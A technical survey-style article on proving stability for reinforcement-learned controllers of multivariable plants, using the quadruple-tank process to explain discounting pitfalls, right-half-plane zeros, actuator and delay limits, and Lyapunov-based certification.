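# Stability guarantees for learned controllers that regulate several interacting variables

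## What does it mean for a learned controller to hold several variables steady?

Control theory studies how to keep a system's measured quantities near chosen values by acting on the system. A thermostat, for example, controls one temperature with one heater. Many systems have several quantities to hold steady at once, and an action aimed at one disturbs the others. Adding heat at the bottom of a distillation column changes both the temperature there and the purity at the top. For much of the twentieth century, engineers designed controllers for such systems by hand and proved for many designs that the system would settle. Researchers now also train neural networks to do this, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. This training doesn't prove that the system will settle, so researchers have to prove that separately.

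Engineers call the regulated system the *plant* and the rule that acts on it the *controller*, or in reinforcement learning the *policy*. The plant's *state* is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what it will do next. *Inputs* are the quantities the controller can set. *Outputs* are the quantities it must hold steady, each at a target value called its *set point*. *Feedback* means computing the inputs from measurements of the plant, so the plant and controller continually affect each other. Together they form the *closed loop*. Stability is a property of the whole loop, so the same network can stabilize one plant but destabilize another.

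### Four tanks and two pumps

Engineers at the Lund Institute of Technology built a convenient example, the quadruple-tank process, in 1996. *Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process* (Johansson, Horch et al., 1999) describes its use in a graduate course. Tanks 1 and 2 stand at the bottom, with tank 3 above tank 1 and tank 4 above tank 2. Every tank drains through a hole in its floor, the upper ones into the tanks below them. Pump 1 feeds tanks 1 and 4, and pump 2 feeds tanks 2 and 3, so each pump affects the levels in both lower tanks. The task is to hold those two levels steady by setting the two pump voltages.

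Write $h_i$ for the water level in tank $i$, $A_i$ for its cross-section, $a_i$ for the cross-section of its hole, $g$ for gravity and $v_1, v_2$ for the voltages. Water leaves tank $i$ through its hole at the rate $q_i = a_i\sqrt{2gh_i}$, and the levels obey

$$A_1 \frac{dh_1}{dt} = \gamma_1 k_1 v_1 + q_3 - q_1$$

$$A_2 \frac{dh_2}{dt} = \gamma_2 k_2 v_2 + q_4 - q_2$$

$$A_3 \frac{dh_3}{dt} = (1-\gamma_2)\, k_2 v_2 - q_3$$

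$$A_4 \frac{dh_4}{dt} = (1-\gamma_1)\, k_1 v_1 - q_4$$

Each line is a water balance, in which the volume in the tank changes at the rate of inflow minus outflow. The first term on the right is the inflow from a pump. Pump $i$ delivers a flow of $k_i v_i$, and a valve set before the run sends the fraction $\gamma_i$ to the lower tank on the pump's own side and the rest to the upper tank on the other side. For the lower tanks, the middle term is the water falling in from above. The term with the minus sign is the outflow through the hole, which grows with the square root of the level because deeper water pushes harder.

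*Appendix 14.1*, a textbook supplement that uses Johansson's model, lists an operating point with both pumps at 3 volts. The water levels are 12.4 and 12.7 cm in the lower tanks and 1.8 and 1.4 cm in the upper tanks, which are all 20 cm high. With these figures, the model's equations give an inflow to tank 1 of about 11 cubic centimetres a second. Roughly 7 of them come straight from pump 1, and the other 4 fall from tank 3, which pump 2 fills. More than a third of the water entering tank 1 therefore comes from pump 2, which is meant to control the level in tank 2.

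### Settling, defined

The closed-loop system is $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x))$, where $x$ is the state and $\pi$ the policy. An *equilibrium* is a state $x^*$ at which the right-hand side is zero, so a system that starts there remains there. At equilibrium, inflow equals outflow in every tank.

An equilibrium $x^*$ is *stable* if for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that any start within $\delta$ of $x^*$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of it for all time. A small push therefore has only a small effect. The state need not return to $x^*$. For example, a marble on a level table satisfies the definition if friction stops it soon after a light tap. *Asymptotic stability* also requires $x(t)$ to converge to $x^*$ from every nearby start. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which $x(t)$ converges to $x^*$. For the tanks, this region should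 ideally cover every combination of levels between empty and full, because a proof that covers only the last half-centimetre around the target is of little use to an operator starting from empty.

None of these definitions includes the set point, so a closed loop can satisfy them and still settle at 11 cm when the target is 12.4 cm. Engineers call the remaining error an *offset*.

With constant voltages, the four tanks settle without a controller because a tank that is too full drains faster. In the model, a small error in tank 1 near the operating point above has a time constant of about 63 seconds, the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. The controller's job is to move the levels to new set points and cancel disturbances. Since the tanks are stable without it, any instability in the closed loop comes from the feedback.

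The standard hand-designed rule is proportional-integral (PI) control. With $r$ for the set points, $y$ for the measured levels and $e = r - y$ for the error,

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_P\, e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(s)\, ds .$$

The proportional term $K_P e$ adjusts the pump voltages in proportion to the present error. Alone it usually leaves an offset, because if the new level needs more than the baseline voltage $u_0$, the term can provide the extra voltage only while some error remains. The integral term accumulates past error and keeps changing until the error is zero, so the closed loop can come to rest only at the set point, provided the pumps can deliver the required flow. For two tanks, $e$ and $u$ have two entries each, and $K_P$ and $K_I$ are two-by-two matrices. If the matrices are diagonal, each pump responds to only one level, and the controller is two separate loops that interact only through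 the water.

### Training a policy on several set points

Reinforcement learning replaces the formula for $u$ with a neural network and the designer's calculation with trial and error. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, offer a set of simulated chemical processes for this purpose, the four tanks among them. A run, or *episode*, begins from a randomly drawn starting state. At each time step the network receives the state and outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve over possible voltages. The program draws an action from the curve, the simulator advances, and a reward follows. In PC-Gym the reward is

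$$r_{t+1} = -(\bar{x}_{t+1} - \bar{x}^*)^\top Q\,(\bar{x}_{t+1} - \bar{x}^*) - (\bar{u}_t - \bar{u}_{t-1})^\top R\,(\bar{u}_t - \bar{u}_{t-1}),$$

a weighted sum of squared distances from the set points, plus a charge for jerking the actuators about. The bars mark quantities rescaled to a common range. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta^t r_{t+1}\right],$$

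the expected total over $T$ steps, where the *discount factor* $\beta$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. (Most papers write $\gamma$ for it, a letter the tank valves already occupy.) A second network, the critic, usually estimates how much reward will follow from a given state or action, and the algorithm makes actions that beat the estimate more likely. After training, engineers commonly drop the randomness and use the centre of the bell curve.

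The four tanks were hard to control. Bloor and colleagues trained three common algorithms for 50,000 time steps each and compared them with an "oracle", an optimising controller that has a perfect model of the plant. The learned policies' normalised reward fell short of the oracle's by 0.58 to 0.95 on the four tanks, compared with 0.008 to 0.016 on a chemical reactor with one set point. The larger shortfall is probably partly because the valves sent only a fifth of each pump's water directly to its own lower tank. The best of the three algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic, had the highest median reward and consistent results, but it still left a significant offset in tank 1.

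A single total error cannot show that every variable is held steady, because a policy can reduce the error in one variable while increasing it in another. This trade-off gets worse when the targets move in opposite directions. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), a benchmark of controller tuning, requires a higher level in tank 1 and a lower level in tank 2 at the same time. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system for explaining what trained agents do, uses the tanks as a test case because their coupling can make parts of the reward conflict.

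### Internal needs as set points

Biology has its own version of the problem. An animal has to hold its temperature, blood sugar, water and salt near their targets, and eating or running moves several of them together. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that the reward an animal learns from is itself a measure of regulation. They place the internal state $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$ in a space with one axis per need and define a *drive*, the deviation from the targets $h_i^*$:

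$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}.$$

With $m = n = 2$ this is Euclidean distance. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive, $D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$, so food gives a large reward to a hungry animal and a negative reward to an overfed one.

Their central theorem is that maximising discounted reward and minimising discounted deviation pick out the same behaviour. A line of algebra gives the reason:

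$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \beta^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\beta)\sum_{t \ge 0} \beta^t D_{t+1}.$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the left side can rise only if the discounted deviations on the right fall. The theorem requires $\beta < 1$ because, without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and only the start and end of the path matter. An agent could then move arbitrarily far from its targets and lose nothing if it returned by the end.

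Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, extended the theorem to continuous time, where the reward is minus the rate of change of the drive. In their model, the internal state also runs down while the agent does nothing, so the agent must keep regulating it. Their simulated agent used neural networks to approximate both how its body works and the future cost of each state, and it learned to head for whichever resource it lacked. They left theoretical results on the learning algorithm's stability to later work. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, ran a similar agent with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2.

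In this literature, "stability" means a small discounted sum of deviations. This is weaker than asymptotic stability, because a policy can minimize the sum without the state ever converging. The best policy sometimes moves a variable away from its target. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, in which body temperature temporarily leaves its set point because the heat helps return immune signals to theirs.

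*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) replaces the target points with preferred ranges and reduces the reward for an external task by a weighted penalty for leaving those ranges. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at the task from making up for internal collapse. Subtracting a penalty does not seem enough on its own, because with any fixed weight, a large enough task reward outweighs a given deviation.

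### Why a high reward does not imply stability

Stability must hold from every starting state in a region and for all future time, but the training objective only averages over some starting states for a limited time. A controller can therefore do well in training and still fail from a starting state that training didn't include, from one whose failure barely changed the average, or after the time limit.

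A policy's training score covers only what happens before the episode ends. In PC-Gym, a four-tank episode lasts 1,000 seconds, so a policy that holds the tank levels near their targets for that long incurs no penalty if the levels would drift slowly away afterwards.

Starting states are sampled, so an awkward one, such as tank 4 full and tank 2 empty, may hardly ever come up. If a policy fails on one run in 200 and a failed run has ten times the cost of a normal one, the average cost rises by 4.5%, which is easy to overlook in a noisy learning curve.

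Discounting is the subtlest of the three, because it can spoil even a perfect optimum on a known plant. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, study linear plants with quadratic costs, where one can compute the best policy exactly. One of their examples has two coupled variables and a single input:

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{bmatrix} -0.97 & 0 \\ 3.88 & 0.97 \end{bmatrix} x_k + \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} u_k .$$

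This plant is stable without control, but the optimal policy makes it unstable for every discount factor from 0.02 to 0.12. The matrices show how this can happen. A positive input $u$ lowers the second variable by $u$ at the next step, but it also raises the first by $2u$. One step later, the first variable raises the second by $3.88 \times 2u$, nearly eight times the initial reduction. A heavily discounted objective gives little weight to that later rise. Below 0.02, the optimal policy barely acts, so the plant remains stable. Above 0.12, the later rise has enough weight in the objective to restrain the controller.

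The example reflects a general fact about discounting. Without discounting, the optimal cost-to-go can serve as a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose decrease along every trajectory proves that the system settles. With discounting, as de Brusse and colleagues show, it is a Lyapunov function for a different system, one in which every step shrinks the state by an extra factor $\sqrt{\beta}$. The state of the real plant could therefore grow by a factor of up to $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ per step. At $\beta = 0.99$, a common choice, that is half a percent per step, or a factor of about 2.7 over 200 steps. This growth need not occur, but optimality doesn't rule it out.

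In theory, a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the optimal controller stable. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proved a slightly weaker form of this for nonlinear plants. From any bounded set of starting states, the state ends up within any chosen distance of the target if the discount factor is high enough. *Finite-Horizon Discounted Optimal Control* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to costs that stop after a fixed number of steps, where stability also depends on the horizon. A suitable reward can help too. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a known Lyapunov function into the cost and proves that the discounted optimum is then locally stable.

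These theorems all apply to the optimal policy or one provably close to it, and a trained network is not automatically either. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives how far from optimal a policy can be before stability is at risk, and notes that reinforcement learning often produces highly suboptimal policies when data are scarce.

### A trained policy that was unstable in a few runs

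Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, found the problem in an easy task. A simulated robot holds a peg and must touch a surface at a given position with a given force. The surface's stiffness varies between 1 and 31 from run to run. A simple feedback rule with a suitable gain performs the task without error or oscillation. The researchers instead trained a small network with the popular algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation). As precautions, they penalised abrupt actions, made episodes about four times as long as the peg needs to reach its goal, and gave the network the accumulated error as an extra input. The extra input alone had improved the score tenfold.

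The learning curve levelled off and looked healthy. The policy was then tested at intervals, each time on 8,000 runs lasting 16 seconds, twice as long as in training. In a few runs the peg oscillated or drifted off. More training made the policy less stable, although the reward stayed almost the same. The share of runs ending with an error above 0.2 rose from 0.06% after 5,000 training episodes to 0.14% after 6,000 and 0.85% after 9,000.

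Song and colleagues explain this by noting that a policy's stability depends on each individual plant, here each surface, whereas its expected reward depends on the whole mixture of plants. For a plain proportional controller acting on the force every 0.002 seconds, the task's numbers give a maximum gain before oscillation of roughly 9 on the softest surface and 0.3 on the stiffest. A network that pushes hard to gain speed on most surfaces can therefore exceed the limit on a few. They attribute the drift to finite horizons, because the network held the peg near the goal for as long as training lasted, although the closed loop's true equilibrium lay elsewhere. The discount factor may also have contributed, since at 0.99 per step and 500 steps a second, an error one second ahead counts for less than 1% as much as a present one.

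The policy had fewer than one bad run in a hundred until Song and colleagues varied the stiffness and the robot's response times beyond the training range. Most runs then missed the required accuracy. A version trained under a stability constraint still met it, apart from 8 slightly larger errors in 8,000 runs. Song and colleagues tested a single simulated task, and they leave open how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Their result is enough to show that a policy can be unstable despite a good average, a flat learning curve and thousands of test runs.

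### Four failures and three remedies

Four ways a learned controller can fail in the tanks matter below. In *slow divergence*, the levels drift away from their set points, as the peg did, perhaps long after monitoring has ended. *Windup* happens when a pump is already at full power and the accumulated error keeps growing, so the level overshoots badly once the pump could ease off. *Joint oscillation* arises between loops that are each steady alone. For example, pump 1 corrects tank 1 but disturbs tank 2, pump 2 responds, and the effect of its correction returns to tank 1 through tank 3. A policy can also *cross a limit*, for example by flooding a tank on the way to a set point it could have held. Real rigs have limits on both pump flows and tank levels. *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) sets bounds on the flows of both pumps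 and on all four levels.

Penalizing failures in the reward helps reduce them. When Bloor and colleagues tried this on their reactor, which had to stay between 321 and 327 kelvin, the measured rate of violations fell from 7.3% to 0.03%. That is a large improvement, but for the reasons given earlier, a low measured rate does not guarantee that the reactor will stay within those limits.

Engineers can obtain guarantees in three other ways. The first is to check the network after training, by finding a Lyapunov function for the finished closed loop and verifying it over a whole region of states. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) takes this approach, though the check may fail. The second is to restrict the network beforehand so that no setting of its weights can destabilise the plant. Song and colleagues' constraint does this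 by limiting how sharply the network's output can change with its input, which may exclude some good policies. The third is to leave the network unchanged and correct its actions at run time, with a filter that alters an action only when it would lead out of the allowed states. Such filters usually use barrier functions, which mark the edge of those states. All three methods depend on some model of the plant, even if it is only a bound on how strongly the plant can respond.

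## Which limits bind every controller, however it was trained?

Some limits on regulation follow from the plant's equations alone, so engineers can work them out before they choose a controller. The limits are the same for a PI rule, a neural network and a person operating the pumps by hand. Training cannot remove them, and a stability proof that appears to violate one of them contains a mistake.

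### Enough independent inputs

Near an operating point, a constant change $\Delta u$ in the inputs eventually moves the outputs by $\Delta y = G\,\Delta u$, where the *gain matrix* $G$ lists how far each output finally moves per unit of each input. Holding $m$ outputs at arbitrary set points means solving this equation for every $\Delta y$, which requires at least $m$ inputs and a gain matrix of rank $m$. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees*, start from the required number of inputs before designing any network. Smooth nonlinear plants also need at least $m$ inputs. If each constant input leads to one steady state, then with fewer inputs than outputs the reachable steady outputs form a surface with fewer dimensions than the output space, and almost every set point lies off it.

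The four tanks have two pumps for two levels, so the count is right, but the rank depends on the valves. Write $F_i = k_i v_i$ for the flow from pump $i$. At rest, the outflows of the lower tanks are

$$q_1 = \gamma_1 F_1 + (1-\gamma_2)F_2, \qquad q_2 = (1-\gamma_1)F_1 + \gamma_2 F_2 .$$

These equations are exact for the nonlinear model, because the square root enters only through $q_i$. Suppose an operator wants $d$ more flow through tank 1 and $d$ less through tank 2. Solving for the pumps gives

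$$\Delta F_1 = \frac{d}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2-1}, \qquad \Delta F_2 = -\frac{d}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2-1}.$$

At the operating point described earlier, the valve splits are 0.70 and 0.60. Shifting 1 cubic centimetre a second of flow from tank 2 to tank 1 raises the level in tank 1 by about 2.3 cm and lowers it in tank 2 by about 2.7 cm. This requires raising pump 1 from 3 volts to 4 and lowering pump 2 from 3 volts to 2. If the splits added up to 1.02, the same shift would require 15 volts more on pump 1 and 15 volts less on pump 2, so pump 2 would have to run backwards.

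Wafi and Widjiantoro (2022) point out in *Distributed Estimation with Decentralized Control for Quadruple-Tank Process* that the matrix is singular when $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$ is exactly 1. The two outflows then keep the ratio $\gamma_1 : \gamma_2$ whatever the pumps do, so the controller can choose only one of the levels freely. At other settings, the choice of levels is still restricted because the pumps cannot reverse. With splits of 0.70 and 0.60, the steady level in tank 1 must be between 0.29 and 3.5 times the level in tank 2.

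For a general plant, moving the outputs by a distance $d$ in the least favourable direction takes an input change of size $d/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $G$. When $\sigma$ is small, even small corrections in that direction need large input changes, so the actuators reach their limits early.

### Moving the wrong way first

Some plants have enough inputs but respond in the wrong direction before they respond in the right one. The argument uses the Laplace transform, $\hat y(s) = \int_0^\infty y(t)e^{-st}\,dt$. For a linear plant that starts from rest, $\hat y(s) = P(s)\,\hat u(s)$, where the *transfer matrix* $P(s)$ describes the plant's response to its inputs over time, and $P(0)$ is the gain matrix. A positive number $z$ is a *right-half-plane zero* if $P(z)$ loses rank, so that some nonzero set of output weights $w$ satisfies $w^\top P(z) = 0$. Then

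$$\int_0^\infty w^\top y(t)\, e^{-zt}\, dt \;=\; w^\top P(z)\,\hat u(z) \;=\; 0 .$$

The factor $e^{-zt}$ is always positive, so $w^\top y$ cannot be positive throughout. If this combination of outputs settles at a higher value, it must spend some time below its starting value.

The derivation uses the plant and the fact that it starts from rest, but it does not depend on how the controller chooses the input $u(t)$. The input can come from a network with memory, a random policy or a perfect planner, provided it does not grow as fast as $e^{zt}$.

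The same integral also gives the depth of the dip. Suppose $w^\top y$ stays at or above $c > 0$ from time $t_s$ onwards. That later stretch contributes at least $c\,e^{-zt_s}/z$ to the integral, and the earlier stretch has to cancel it, so the dip must reach a depth of at least

$$\frac{c}{e^{z t_s} - 1}.$$

Settling faster therefore means a deeper dip. The constraint doesn't fix exactly when the dip occurs. In the familiar case, a stable plant with one input and one output first responds to a sudden constant input in the wrong direction if it has an odd number of positive zeros (Hoagg and Bernstein, 2007).

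### Two valve settings

In the tanks, none of the four pump-to-level responses goes the wrong way when taken alone. A right-half-plane zero can arise only from their combination. Johansson and colleagues showed that the zeros of the linearised model solve

$$\gamma_1\gamma_2\,(T_3 s+1)(T_4 s+1) = (1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2),$$

where $T_3$ and $T_4$ are the time constants of the upper tanks. The left side equals $\gamma_1\gamma_2$ at $s=0$ and grows with $s$, so a positive solution exists exactly when the right side is larger than $\gamma_1\gamma_2$. That happens when $\gamma_1+\gamma_2 < 1$, or, with equal pump flows, when more water goes to the upper tanks than to the lower ones.

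Wafi and Widjiantoro list figures for one setting on each side of the boundary. The table uses these figures to show what each setting requires when the operator again wants 1 cubic centimetre a second more through tank 1 and 1 less through tank 2.

| | Splits 0.70 and 0.60 | Splits 0.43 and 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of splits | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| Larger zero (per second) | −0.017 | +0.013 |
| Change in pump 1's flow (cm³/s) | +3.3 | −4.3 |
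| Change in pump 2's flow (cm³/s) | −3.3 | +4.3 |
| Immediate change in tank 1's inflow (cm³/s) | +2.3 | −1.9 |
| Final change in tank 1's inflow (cm³/s) | +1.0 | +1.0 |

At the second setting, most of tank 1's water comes from pump 2 by way of tank 3. Raising the level in tank 1 while lowering it in tank 2 therefore means slowing pump 1 and speeding up pump 2. Tank 1's direct supply drops at once, but the extra water arrives only as tank 3 fills.

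The weights $w$ at this setting are roughly 0.85 and −1, so the constrained quantity is close to the difference between the two levels. By the bound above, changing that difference within 30 seconds requires a dip more than twice as large as the change. Allowing three minutes reduces the minimum dip to 11% of the change. Raising both levels together has little effect on the constrained quantity, so the bound barely restricts it. The conflicting set points in *Numbers Beat Words*, one level up and the other down, are therefore close to the worst request for a plant of this kind. A controller can shift the wrong-way movement from one tank to the other, since only the weighted combination has to dip, but it cannot eliminate that movement.

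In the course that Johansson and colleagues describe, the students' PI loops could respond to frequencies up to 0.1 radians per second at the easier setting but only 0.006 at the harder one. Some students stopped the slow experiments because they thought their design was faulty.

Learned controllers behave as the derivation predicts. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, trained four algorithms on a simulated chemical reactor with a zero at about 2.8 per second and compared them with a classical optimal controller that had a full model of the plant. Under all five controllers, the output first moved the wrong way. The learned controllers were faster, with rise times of 0.6 to 2.3 seconds compared with 3.9, but the fastest overshot by 34.5%. They also tolerated much less error in the plant's gain before becoming unstable, 1.8 to 2.5 decibels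 compared with 40 for the classical design.

Training cannot remove the zero, so the remedy is to change the plant, which in the tanks only requires turning a valve. Zeros depend on where the sensors and actuators are, as *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) explains with examples such as a reversing car and an aircraft changing altitude.

A valve that moves during operation creates a different difficulty. Rusli, Ang and Braatz built a rig whose zero crosses between the half-planes over time, and report in *A Quadruple Tank Process Control Experiment* that no linear feedback controller can handle it. This is probably because the correct direction for both pumps reverses at the crossing, as the table shows. A nonlinear policy with memory might be able to infer from recent data which side the zero is on, so this limit may not apply to neural networks.

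### What replaces the zero in a nonlinear plant

For a nonlinear plant, the integral constraint is only an approximation, accurate for small movements around an operating point. Its exact counterpart concerns the plant's internal motion, which is how the rest of the state moves while the outputs stay exactly at their set points. This motion may settle or diverge.

In the tanks, one can answer this from the full equations. To keep both lower levels constant, the pumps have to make up whatever the upper tanks fail to supply, so $\gamma_1F_1 = q_1 - q_3$ and $\gamma_2F_2 = q_2 - q_4$. Substituting these flows into the balances for the upper tanks gives

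$$A_3\frac{dh_3}{dt} = \frac{1-\gamma_2}{\gamma_2}(q_2-q_4) - q_3, \qquad A_4\frac{dh_4}{dt} = \frac{1-\gamma_1}{\gamma_1}(q_1-q_3) - q_4 .$$

Suppose tank 3 is slightly too full. Pump 1 slows to compensate, so tank 4 receives less water. Pump 2 then speeds up to maintain the level in tank 2, which sends even more water to tank 3. If the splits add up to less than 1, each pass through this loop enlarges the error. At the second setting in the table, a small error doubles about every 54 seconds until an upper tank overflows or runs dry, or a pump reaches its limit.

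The boundary at $\gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$ is exact for the nonlinear model at every water level, and only the speed of the runaway varies with the level. The runaway also matters for reward design, because a reward based only on the levels in the two lower tanks would give a perfect score to a policy that drives the upper tanks towards a limit.

### Delays and actuator limits

The tanks drain by themselves, so weak pumps restrict which levels are reachable but do not make the plant unstable. In a plant that is unstable without control, weak actuators are more dangerous. Let $\xi$ be the part of the state that grows when left alone, and suppose it obeys

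$$\dot\xi = \alpha\,\xi + \mu, \qquad |\mu| \le c,$$

where $\alpha > 0$ is the growth rate and $\mu$ is the combined effect of the inputs, which the actuators limit to $c$. Once $|\xi|$ exceeds $c/\alpha$, the growth is stronger than the largest possible correction, and $\xi$ increases whatever the controller does. The region of attraction therefore has to lie within $|\xi| < c/\alpha$. The plant's stable directions face no such restriction.

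A delay shrinks the region further. If a command takes $\tau$ seconds to act and no earlier commands are on their way, $\xi$ grows by a factor $e^{\alpha\tau}$ before the first correction arrives. The recoverable states are then those with $|\xi| < (c/\alpha)\,e^{-\alpha\tau}$. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) simulates a one-metre pole balanced on a moving cart, whose tilt has a growth rate $\alpha$ of about 3.3 per second. At that rate, a delay of a fifth of a second would roughly halve the recoverable set.

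An unstable plant that also has a right-half-plane zero is harder still. Suppose the unstable part grows by a factor $p > 1$ per time step and the plant has a zero at $q > 1$, the discrete-time equivalent of the right half-plane. Xu and colleagues use the classical result that any stabilising linear controller amplifies sensor noise, at the worst frequency, by at least

$$\left|\frac{pq-1}{p-q}\right| .$$

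In one simulated pole-balancing task, a camera watches a single point on the pole. If that point is at the tip, there is no zero. The minimum amplification is about 2.1 if the point is at 90% of the pole's height and about 3.9 at 70%. Analogous bounds exist for plants with several inputs and outputs, and for nonlinear, time-varying controllers, a class that includes neural networks. Havre and Skogestad's *Achievable performance of multivariable systems with unstable zeros and poles* derives bounds for multivariable plants that hold for any controller. One is the minimum input activity that an unstable plant requires, so no policy can stabilize a plant whose actuators cannot supply it.

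For nonlinear plants, one part of the delay limit still holds exactly, since no controller can affect the output before its command arrives. The formulas for the recoverable set become local estimates, and they can be too pessimistic. For example, a fallen pendulum with enough room can be swung up again, but the linear model leaves this manoeuvre out.

### Why hard plants are also hard to learn

The same properties of a plant affect how much data an algorithm needs to find a good controller. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that improve a policy by estimating how its cost changes with its parameters. It considers linear plants with quadratic costs and a fixed budget of input energy. The proof compares two plants that produce almost the same data but have clearly different gradients, so an algorithm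 that cannot tell the plants apart must get at least one of the gradients wrong.

For an unstable plant with one state, the unavoidable error in the gradient grows without limit as the input's effect on the state goes to zero. Stable plants can be hard too. In a chain where each state feeds twice its value into the next, the minimum error is proportional to

$$\frac{4^n}{\sqrt{NT}}$$

for large $n$ and $NT$, where $n$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of experiments, each $T$ steps long. One more state quadruples the error, and compensating for that takes sixteen times as much data.

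Xu and colleagues tested the connection on the cart and pole. They hid more and more of the pole from the camera, starting at the top, and compared reinforcement learning with a method that first fits a model and then designs a robust controller for it. Both methods needed more data and ended with worse performance as the theoretical limit tightened. Camera noise did more damage when less of the pole was visible.

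A newer result covers every algorithm that turns recorded data into a linear controller. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, studied linear plants with noisy, partial measurements. Once there is enough data, the expected cost above the optimum is at least

$$\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H\,\mathcal{I}^{-1}\right)$$

for the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the one under study. Here $H$ measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller is designed for slightly wrong plant parameters, and $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much one recorded run reveals about those parameters. Learning is expensive when the data reveal little about the parameters that matter most. Giving the algorithm a longer history of measurements doesn't avoid the bound. Fitting a model and then computing its optimal controller comes within a factor of two of it as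 the data grow, so a cleverer algorithm has little left to gain in that regime.

One of the paper's examples has a zero at a distance $\xi$ from the plant's poles. As $\xi$ shrinks, the optimal cost rises, but the cost of learning rises faster. Halving $\xi$ doubles the number of runs needed to come within a given percentage of the optimum. In another example, the optimal cost stays nearly constant while the cost of learning grows without limit, so a plant can be easy to control when its model is known but very hard to learn. This happens because accurate sensors and a low penalty on control effort make the optimal controller aggressive, which leaves it little tolerance for errors in the model.

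These results may partly explain why the policies that Bloor and colleagues trained on the four tanks fell far short of the oracle. The splits were 0.2 each, so the plant had a right-half-plane zero. The zero alone cannot account for the shortfall, because the oracle faced the same wrong-way response, but the extra difficulty of learning to control such a plant could account for part of it. Repeating the training with splits that add up to more than 1 would test this directly.

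## How can a neural network controller be proved stable after training?

The standard way to prove that a closed loop settles is to find a quantity that keeps falling until the state reaches its target, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this idea into a theorem in 1892, and it applies unchanged to a trained network. The hard part is finding a suitable quantity and checking that it falls at every state in a region, since a region contains infinitely many states.

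### Lyapunov's theorem

In continuous time the closed loop is $\dot x = f(x,\pi(x))$. In discrete time it is $x_{k+1} = g(x_k)$, where $g$ combines the plant and the policy over one step. Measure the state from the equilibrium, so that the equilibrium sits at zero. A *Lyapunov function* on a bounded region $B$ around zero is a continuous function $V$ with $V(0)=0$ and $V(x)>0$ everywhere else in $B$, which falls along every trajectory:

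$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) < 0 \ \text{ (continuous time)}, \qquad V(g(x)) - V(x) < 0 \ \text{ (discrete time)}$$

for every nonzero $x$ in $B$. By the chain rule, the continuous-time expression is the rate at which $V$ changes as the state moves, so there $V$ also needs a gradient. If such a function exists, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

The same function gives an estimate of the region of attraction, the *sublevel set* $\Omega_\rho = \{x : V(x)\le\rho\}$, with $\rho$ small enough that the set lies inside $B$. A continuous trajectory that starts in this set stays there, because $V$ would have to rise for it to cross the boundary, where $V=\rho$. A falling $V$ does not guarantee this for all of $B$, because a trajectory can leave $B$ while $V$ is still falling and enter a region where the conditions on $V$ have not been checked.

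The state also converges to the equilibrium. Since $V$ decreases and cannot drop below zero, it approaches some limit. If that limit were a positive number $\ell$, the state would stay in the part of $\Omega_\rho$ where $V\ge\ell$, which is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium. By continuity, $V$ falls there at no less than some fixed positive rate, so it would drop below $\ell$ in finite time, a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium. Every sublevel set of this kind is an inner estimate of the region of attraction, meaning that the region contains the whole set and may extend beyond it.

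In discrete time the state moves in jumps, so it could leave $B$ without landing on the boundary. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, rule this out using a larger set that contains every state reachable from $B$ in one step. They compute the lowest value $c^*$ that $V$ takes in the part of this set outside $B$, and choose $\rho<c^*$. A jump out of $B$ from a state where $V\le\rho$ would then have to raise $V$, which would violate the decrease condition.

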